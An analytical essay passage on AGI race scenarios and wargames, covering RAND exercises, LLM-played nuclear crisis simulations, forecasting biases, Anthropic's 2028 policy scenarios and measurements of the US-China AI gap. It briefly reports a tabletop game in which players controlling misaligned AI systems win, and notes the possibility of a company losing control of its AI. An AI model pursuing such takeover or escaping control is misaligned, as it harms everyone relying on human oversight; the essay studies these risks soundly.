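In the Two Moonshots scenario, players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for the government's support. In the six runs that Predd and colleagues report, players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected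 how seriously they considered helping American AI at the risk of a crisis with China. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

This fits Karl Mueller's warning that belief in a coming breakthrough can itself lead to conflict. But the beliefs weren't assigned at random. People who already favour confronting China may find the first-mover claim more convincing, so their hawkishness may cause the belief rather than result from it. RAND could test whether the belief makes people more hawkish by telling half of the groups that intelligence analysts expect the lead to last for years, and the other half that analysts expect it to vanish within months.

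Two Moonshots scripts China's actions instead of having someone play China, and simulated staff give the players courses of action to discuss. Schelling's argument for games therefore hardly applies. The exercise can show how Americans might argue about a Chinese AGI programme, but not how China would respond to their decisions.

The format predates concern about AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 "Day After" exercise about a conflict between the United States and Iran. RAND ran it six times in five months, revising it along the way. Revising an exercise makes it better for teaching, but it also means the six runs did not all test the same thing.

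RAND has also run these games with senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing members of a Cabinet. These officials know how their governments make decisions, so their reactions are more informative than those of students. However, the crisis they faced concerned risks from AI, not a race for power between states.

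### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, has a tabletop exercise in which players take opposing sides and one of them plays the AI systems. The nonprofit offers on its *About Us* page to run the exercise for other groups.

Two variants give different countries the role of peacemaker. In "Plan A", an American government that is unusually competent and worried about AI leads an international agreement to pause development. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the competent and worried one, and it also refuses to accept American dominance. The player in charge of the AI draws the AI's goals from a mix of good and bad ones. The game starts about nine months before superintelligence.

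In one session of Plan A, the humans paused AI development and won easily. The AI systems won easily in a session of Optimal China, where China could offer nothing that a determined United States wanted and even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support its proposal. The contrast suggests that the leader in AI has the most power to stop the race, as well as the best chance of winning it. But the designers had already given the United States most of the computing power and left China little time, and a bolder Chinese team might have done better.

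The Optimal China session also produced an example of what Schelling had in mind. Conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power with them. Taiwan's monthly output of chips then equalled a much larger share of the remaining computing power, so the island mattered more than it had before the strikes. None of the written scenarios described so far includes this development, though an author working alone could have thought of it.

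### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Researchers who cannot recruit hundreds of experts can have language models play instead. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) reports the results of 21 simulated nuclear crises played by three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself.

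The models led two fictional states, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. In each turn, both models

1. assessed the situation and each other's credibility,
2. predicted the opponent's next move,
3. announced an intention, and
4. chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

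The models chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked the actions on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The state that chose the higher-ranked action gained territory, and it gained more if the gap was larger. The game ended when the territorial balance reached five points in either state's favour. Actions from nuclear signalling upwards had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by accident, and only the state that suffered the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

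Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum, and 12 had a deadline between 12 and 20 turns. The win counts in the table exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
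| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached an action ranked at or above a tactical nuclear strike. Payne treats this as nuclear use, but two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats, so nuclear weapons may have been detonated in fewer games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a lower but still extreme action.

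When one side used a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It typically went no further than deploying tactical nuclear weapons closer to the front when there was no deadline, but ended up threatening cities when there was one. In one 12-turn game against GPT-5.2, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won outright. Payne suspects that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit.

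The deadline may not be the whole explanation. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of them far more alarming. In one, failing to strike first means "certain destruction", and in another, "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

### The rising state and the declining hegemon

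In two of Payne's seven scenarios, a rising state challenges the dominant one. Alpha is the rising state in one scenario and Beta in the other. Payne compares the results with power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger is catching up with the dominant state.

As the rising state, Claude wrote that this was its "decisive moment". As the declining hegemon, it expressed concern that giving way would invite challenges around the world. In one such game against GPT-5.2, Claude announced on turn 40 that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, then threatened the enemy's cities. Payne reports that in every power-transition game, the models discussed a closing window of opportunity and acting before the balance shifted. He counts this as strong support for the theory.

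The evidence for this view is weaker than it looks, because the models' instructions already contained much of this reasoning. The rising state's instructions describe this as its "moment to challenge the established order", and the declining state's include a warning that backing down will trigger "a cascade of challenges globally". Claude wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The evidence also comes from at most six games.

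The shift in power exists only in the scenario's text. Both states begin every scenario with the same forces, and nothing in the published rules strengthens the rising state over time. So the declining state loses nothing by waiting except what its opponent takes from it. The games can therefore show that language models can produce the arguments for preventive war, but not whether a real shift in power would lead them to start one.

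The rules help explain two of Payne's other findings. GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority but lost to the other models in every game without a deadline, and Payne concludes that capability is useless without the will to use it. That may be true of states, but territory in the game depended mainly on which side escalated further, so a large arsenal would count for little if its owner held back. Conceding also nearly always lost territory. Deaths did not count, so a state could destroy its rival's cities and still win.

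Some of the behaviour seems to come from the models themselves. In the power-transition scenarios, GPT-5.2 never went beyond a single limited nuclear strike and lost all three of its games. Under the same rules and the same kind of instructions, Claude played itself in one of these scenarios, and the game ended in a knockout after seven turns.

With only 21 games, small differences are weak evidence. Alpha, which always played the aggressor, won 10 of the 18 games between different models. Payne calls this a modest but consistent advantage for the side that moves first, though a fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 18 tosses about 41 per cent of the time.

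### Changing the goal and the wording

League and Dawson ran a smaller test in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. At first the models set their own goals, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

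League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the goals of the game rather than the character of the models. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that is full of coercive strategy and contains little about de-escalation. Both explanations could be right, since Payne's models behaved differently from one another under the same rules, and League and Dawson's behaved differently once Red had a new goal. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they do not claim to know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

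Letting models write their own moves creates another problem, because someone has to decide what those moves achieve. Glenn Matlin and colleagues' *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025) classifies wargames that use AI partly by how much creative freedom players and adjudicators have. If language models fill both roles, a mistaken assumption from their training could affect both what a state tries and whether it succeeds. For example, if the assumption is that nuclear threats usually work, a model might make one as a player and then rule that it succeeds as the adjudicator.

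The language of the instructions can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models on three scenarios in four languages, 30 times per combination, for 3,240 runs in all. A further test with English and Japanese separates the language of the prompt from the language the model reasons in. If translating the same crisis can change how readily a model recommends a launch, a figure such as Payne's 95 per cent describes one set of models, rules and wording. It is not an estimate of how often states would use nuclear weapons.

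### Would real leaders do the same?

The most direct way to test whether models can stand in for people is to have both play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares teams of national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' broad responses matched the experts' to a considerable extent, but the models tended to be more aggressive and reacted more to changes in the scenario. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although such traits should greatly affect how people play. The models also simulated discussions in which everyone agreed too easily, whereas real crisis teams argue, and one stubborn adviser sometimes changes the decision.

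Models may handle some parts of a crisis better than others. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked models about the Middle East war that began in February 2026, at 11 points in its first days, giving them only information that was public at each point. The models had finished training before the war started, so they could not have memorised the outcome. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many governments. A race to AGI would involve both, but who would attack or back down is a political question, the kind on which the models did worse.

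Human players are not leaders either. They know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games give players a strong bias towards action because doing nothing is boring. Restraint in a game is therefore better evidence about real leaders than aggression is. Pauly studied declassified records of games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War and found them reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Players who hesitated to use imaginary weapons would probably have hesitated at least as much in a real crisis. Payne suggests that models lack the fear behind such restraint. He also points out that the history of nuclear crises covers only about 80 years, so human restraint may be more fragile than it appears.

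A few old games can be compared with what happened next. In September 1964, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran Sigma II-64, a game about the war in Vietnam, with senior players such as the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and General Curtis LeMay. One question was whether bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In the game, the bombing did not, and the United States was drawn further into the war. The real bombing campaign began in March 1965. North Vietnam kept fighting, and by the end of the year the United States had more than 180,000 troops in the South.

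The Americans who played North Vietnam had therefore judged their opponent well, though their own government went ahead anyway. This is only one success, and people remember the games that came true better than those that did not. The players could also look back on how the same North Vietnamese leaders had fought France for eight years, while players in a game about AGI have no comparable history to draw on.

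## The view that scenarios mislead

Readers have no comparable history to check an AGI scenario against, so they mostly judge it by how plausible it seems. Sceptics think plausibility is a poor guide. They argue that adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to happen, and that authors build their conclusions into their premises. They also argue that a scenario about an AI race can help to start one.

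### How detail persuades

Two events can never be more likely together than either is alone, because

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

and the last term is at most 1. If there is a 10 per cent chance that China will steal a leading American model next year, there is at most a 10 per cent chance that it will steal one and then build AGI first. People who judge the longer story more likely commit the conjunction fallacy.

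Professionals do this too. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and its average answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Its average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, although the combined event cannot happen unless relations are suspended.

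The added event seems to persuade by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about Mr F.'s heart attack and the age of a different man, Mr G., only 29 per cent made the same mistake. A scenario in which each event leads to the next has many such causal links.

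No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Someone who had never considered an invasion of Poland might reasonably think a diplomatic break more likely after reading about one. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low because its members had overlooked a possibility. This is a fair defence of using scenarios to find neglected dangers. But it also means that the estimates depended on which path the question included, and a scenario's author chooses that path.

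Stories also favour plans that succeed, because a plan in which every step works makes a good plot. But plans can fail in many dull ways. A country's lead in AI might end because of a theft, a power shortage or a bet on the wrong research method. If there are ten such mishaps, each with an independent 7 per cent chance of ending the lead, the lead survives only about 48 per cent of the time, even though each mishap alone would look like a weak objection to the story.

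*Burdensome Details*, an essay on the conjunction fallacy, warns that people may accept a large package of unsupported claims because it is built around a few confident ones. The 25 servers and the two-hour limit in *AI 2027* make the Chinese theft easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. In another version of the health survey, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. Only 25 per cent did so when Tversky and Kahneman asked for numbers out of 100 men, and 11 per cent when the students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 futures and estimate how many include China stealing the model, and in how many of those the theft changes who wins.

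### What happened when experts imagined more futures

Philip Tetlock, co-author of the six criteria for counterfactuals, tested whether scenarios improve experts' forecasts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts imagined how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop, working through increasingly specific possibilities. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States.

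According to Econlib's (2006) summary of the book, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and question their own. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but foxes who specialised in the country under discussion did worst in this exercise. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odder possibilities. According to Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and grew as scenarios became more detailed. Scenarios about AI and power are usually detailed and mostly about change, and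 open-minded specialists are among their keenest readers.

A forecaster can make the probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each one by their sum. Only the total of 158 in the table comes from Tetlock's experiment, and the other figures are invented.

| Canada's future | Before the exercise | After it | After it, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays together | 70% | 65% | 41% |
| Loses only Quebec | 20% | 55% | 35% |
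| Breaks up completely | 10% | 38% | 24% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **158%** | **100%** |

Rescaling makes the figures consistent, but the stories still leave the chance of a complete break-up at more than double what it was before the exercise. Canada stayed together, so the Brier penalty on that question rises from 0.09 to 0.35. When Tetlock's experts saw that their numbers did not add up, the hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while the foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

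Spreading probability more evenly does help people who are confident and wrong. An expert who is 95 per cent sure of something that does not happen gets a penalty of 0.90. If imagining alternatives lowers that confidence to 60 per cent, the penalty falls to 0.36. LeCompte also says there is limited evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy.

Scenarios about the past had a clearer benefit. Experts tended to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and imagining how events could have gone differently partly corrected their memories. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock recommends such exercises for recalling how uncertain things once looked. But when experts imagined alternative histories, the probabilities they gave again added up to well over 100 per cent.

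Later evidence suggests that training can prevent much of the harm. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament that began in 2011. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or neither. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but it also warned them not to overpredict change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent. The probability training taught people to check how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more.

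The benefit of scenario training was small. Among people who worked alone, those with no training had an average error score of 0.44 in the first week of a question, compared with 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training. (This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2.) Midway through a question, people with scenario training and those with no training both scored 0.40, while people with probability training scored 0.36. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, likewise found that less than an hour of training against common errors improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. Most of the questions in the study by Mellers and colleagues closed within months, so people might need more than a warning to judge a scenario set in 2040 soundly.

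### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Even a reader who gets the arithmetic right depends on the author's choice of futures. The AI company Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) offers two. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, in the form of a "country of geniuses in a data center".

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| **American policy** | Tightens chip controls, disrupts copying and promotes American AI abroad | Leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls |
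| **Most advanced models** | America leads by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing | China is a few months behind |
| **Use of AI** | American AI underpins the world economy | China adopts AI quickly and sells cheap systems abroad |
| **Power** | America deters aggression and gains leverage over Beijing | The balance shifts towards China |

Anthropic thinks it may be possible to "lock in" the longer lead if the United States and its allies act soon. It wants them to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. Its third policy is to promote American AI exports.

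In the paper, Anthropic does not endorse the strict first-mover claim. It says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by using them better. In scenario two, the United States develops the technology first but still loses ground.

Someone who reads only the paper's introduction will imagine a worse future than the one Anthropic describes in its second scenario. The introduction describes Chinese companies catching up with the United States and "even overtaking" it, and authoritarian governments shaping the rules for AI. In the scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind, and China's influence comes mainly from its large and growing share of cheaper markets.

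The scenarios also change policy and outcome together. In one, the United States acts and leads, while in the other it fails to act and China keeps up. A full comparison would also include a scenario in which the United States acts and China still keeps up, and one in which the United States fails to act but leads anyway.

| | America has a large lead in 2028 | China stays close in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
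| **America tightens its policies** | Anthropic's scenario one | Missing: smuggling continues, or China manages with its own chips and methods |
| **America does not** | Missing: China lacks the money or computing power to keep up anyway | Anthropic's scenario two |

Anthropic's own evidence indicates that both missing scenarios are possible. The company reports that prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, which suggests that controls are hard to enforce. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, so China might struggle even if some loopholes stayed open.

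A policy's value depends on how much it changes the odds. If tighter controls raised the chance of a long American lead from 30 to 50 per cent, they would change the outcome in one case out of five. Comparing one scenario that has both tighter controls and a long lead with another that has neither makes it look as though the controls would change the outcome every time, because it leaves out the worlds where the lead would be the same with or without them.

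Other possible futures fall outside the table because a lead matters less in them. AI might spread through armies and industries so slowly that being a year ahead gives little advantage. Countries might use a mix of American and Chinese systems, so neither side controls a complete set. An American company might build the most advanced AI and then lose control of it. Anthropic warns that a close race could weaken safety, but neither of its scenarios includes such a loss of control.

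Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it supports, which would restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, make its models harder to copy and help it sell abroad. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has a commercial interest in looser controls. Anthropic's interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it makes checking the futures Anthropic left out more important.

An author can build in a conclusion without writing a story, as Sytsma did when he chose the ranges for his feedback terms. This alone is not a defect, because on Norton's account of thought experiments, every sound argument already contains its conclusion in its premises. It becomes a problem when readers mistake a premise for a finding. If Anthropic had added a scenario in which its preferred policies fail, readers could have seen which premises those policies depend on.

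### Ding's criticism and the best defence

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper about two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He compares its style to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions.

One concern is the deadline that scenarios set for transformative AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the technology in 2026 or 2027, and the company now says 2028. Ding jokes that it is always two years away from being two years away. This delay is a reason to be wary of claims that only a short window remains. But other forecasters, including those behind *AI 2027*, moved their dates earlier during 2026, so the delay isn't strong evidence that the window is long.

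Ding's main objection is about how quickly militaries can adopt AI. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", citing a discussion of weapons development in the war in Ukraine. Ding replies that observers have overrated AI's role in drones there, and that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change armies. He also describes an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. They also had to redesign their own jobs, and a whole army would have far more to reorganise.

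Whether chip controls are worthwhile depends partly on how soon AI affects national power. If it takes ten years or more, China will have had time to develop its own chip industry and supply chains in response, and much of the controls' benefit will have faded.

Scenario two also depends on China being better than the United States at putting AI to use. Ding doubts this because Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at only half the American rate. He also questions the assumption that Chinese success in AI would lead to repression around the world, comparing it to the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy. One counterexample to the idea of separate American and Chinese systems is the American company Perplexity, which already lets its subscribers use a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

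Some of his replies are weaker. On distillation, he mostly cites a warning that Anthropic's broad language could harm American AI developers, and questions whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle book piracy claims should be complaining. Neither point refutes the claim that Chinese laboratories depend on copying. He concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the government early access to those a powerful hacking model finds. He also says very little, as one reader commented, about whether AI will improve itself quickly, a possibility that would undermine his comparison with electricity.

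Anthropic can answer that nobody should judge its scenarios as a forecast, because it called them hypothetical and meant them to illustrate a choice. It also discusses some of the objections that Ding accuses it of ignoring. For example, it responds to the worry that controls will make Chinese laboratories more inventive by saying that finding better algorithms itself takes a great deal of computing power.

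But the best defence of the paper is that its policies might be worth adopting even if Ding is probably right. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI arrives by 2028 and spreads quickly. Suppose also that tighter controls would be worth 10 units in that case and cost 1 unit otherwise. Their expected value is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

which is positive, although the fast future is unlikely. This assumes that the controls work. If they had only a one-in-four chance of preserving the lead in the fast future, the benefit would shrink from 2 to 0.5 and the expected value would be −0.3. A supporter of the paper therefore needs a probability for one of the worlds it leaves out, the one in which the United States tightens its policies and China keeps up.

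### Kahn's forecast for Japan

Authors can also build a conclusion into a scenario by extending a trend. In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), the former RAND strategist Herman Kahn expected Japan's output to catch up with America's by about 2000.

The arithmetic looked reasonable. Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of America's and had been growing by about 10 per cent a year, compared with about 4 per cent for the United States. If both rates had continued, Japan would have drawn level in

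ln 5 / ln(1.10/1.04) ≈ 29 years

or around 1999. But Japan's growth slowed to between 4 and 5 per cent a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and to little more than 1 per cent in the 1990s. With Japan growing at 4.5 per cent and the United States at 3, catching up would have taken more than a century. In 2000 Japan's output was about half of America's at market exchange rates.

Kahn wrongly assumed that Japan's fast growth would continue. Much of it had come from adopting foreign technology and moving workers from farms to factories, and Japan could not do either indefinitely. He also expected a rich Japan to seek the military standing of a superpower, with nuclear weapons. Japan became rich but stayed under American protection and never built nuclear weapons. Its example is a warning for anyone who assumes that AI capability will turn into military power.

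Critics can always find one bad forecast, but Tetlock's larger record of forecasts also supports their view. The experts in his study overestimated the probability of change, and by more than well-informed non-specialists did. But a planner who learned from Kahn's mistake to expect no great shifts would also have been wrong, because China's economy was less than half the size of Japan's in 1970 and overtook it in 2010.

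A single event can also change how accurate forecasters look over a long period. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, considered how experts' advantage over other forecasters would have changed if history had gone differently. The advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then. The arrival of AGI could change forecasters' records in a similar way.

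### Do stories of a race encourage racing?

Kahn's book could hardly change Japan's growth rate, but a scenario about an AI race might change how governments behave. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, suppose the shared harm is 3 and a country gives a probability q that its rival will accelerate. The country's expected payoffs are then

- 6 − 5q for careful development
- 5 − 2q for accelerated development

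Accelerating is better when q is above one third. If a scenario persuaded a government to raise q from 25 to 40 per cent, that government would accelerate even though its rival had not changed. When the harm is 1, the same scenario would make no difference, because both countries accelerate whatever they expect.

It is easy to establish that an official has read a scenario, but harder to show that the official made a different decision because of it.

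In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he did not know and worried that China would continue. Similar reasoning leads to disaster in the story's race ending, so the story's warning had not persuaded him to support a pause. But there is no evidence that the story made him more inclined to race either, since many people in Washington already worried about falling behind China.

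Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicts a government AGI project, came out in June 2024, five months before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one. The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner having influenced the commission, but also with both having responded to the same advances in AI and rivalry with China.

Anthropic's paper mentions a White House memo on distillation attacks and a bill on the subject that a House committee had passed unanimously. Both came before the paper's two scenarios, so the scenarios cannot have caused them, though Anthropic's earlier lobbying might have helped. Ding notes that several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy now work for the company. Those hires give Anthropic a way to influence policy, but they don't show how much its scenarios add to that influence.

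A story can also lead to precautions. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether this could happen. About a week later Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film's influence is documented in this case, because Reagan's question after watching it prompted the review.

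Precautions taken in response to a scenario make its accuracy harder to score. If *AI 2027* leads American companies to guard their models better and China then fails to steal one, the forecast will look less accurate because the companies acted on it.

The Cold War also offers a case closer to an AI race. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. This gave politicians an argument for building more missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961 a new estimate, based largely on satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so fear of falling behind cannot have been the only motive for the build-up.

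## What current evidence says about the premises in dispute

Satellite photographs could correct the missile estimates because launchers are large and easy to count. AI capability is harder to observe, but researchers can give American and Chinese models the same tests, estimate how many chips each country has and ask people how much they use AI. By December 2026, researchers had evidence on parts of all five premises of the first-mover claim.

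### Does one country have a lasting lead?

The written scenarios assume leads of different lengths. In *AI 2027*, China is six months behind in mid-2026, and in the more hopeful of Anthropic's two scenarios, it is 12 to 24 months behind in 2028.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about three months behind the best closed models that the public can use. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a closed model had first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models.

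A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November.

Other tests put China further behind. In April 2026 CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about two months behind the best American ones. On CAISI's benchmarks it was about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

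CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

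The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's model was almost level with GPT-5.5 on mathematics contests, but it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Developers cannot train on private tests, even by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

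Some analysts express the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. Even a gap of a few per cent can be important. A model that solves 94 per cent of tasks fails twice as often as one that solves 97 per cent, which makes a large difference in work with many steps.

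The gap also varies by skill and can change quickly. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on British and American government tests of hacking, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three months later, its successor scored 81 per cent on a hacking test on which Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026).

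The American lead in computing power is much larger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and that its biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on more of them this year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to spend just over $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings. Even if two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can run more copies and try more experiments. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument when Chinese models seemed about to catch up with American ones.

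China could narrow that lead too. The country generates twice as much electricity as the United States, according to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*, while American builders face crowded grids, slow permits and local opposition.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may also hold models back, and Raschka's figures exclude any Chinese model that is not open-weight. Suppose the public gap is three months, but the best American company is six months ahead of its own public models and the best Chinese company is one month ahead of its own. The real gap would then be eight months, though nobody outside the companies could measure it.

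The evidence therefore supports an American lead of months, but not yet a lasting one. Measuring the lag on private tests each time a Chinese company releases a major model would help show whether the lead is lasting. If the lag grew over three or four releases, the premise of a lasting lead would look much stronger. Settling the question would require testing the best internal models in both countries, but no outside body has access to them.

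### Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

In *AI 2027*, AI makes the leading company's research on algorithms 25 times as fast by August 2027. Nobody has measured a speedup close to that, but there is now evidence of a smaller one at one company.

Researchers from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. They reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

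If AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra speed, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project inferred from the same study. However, METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and AI would then make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

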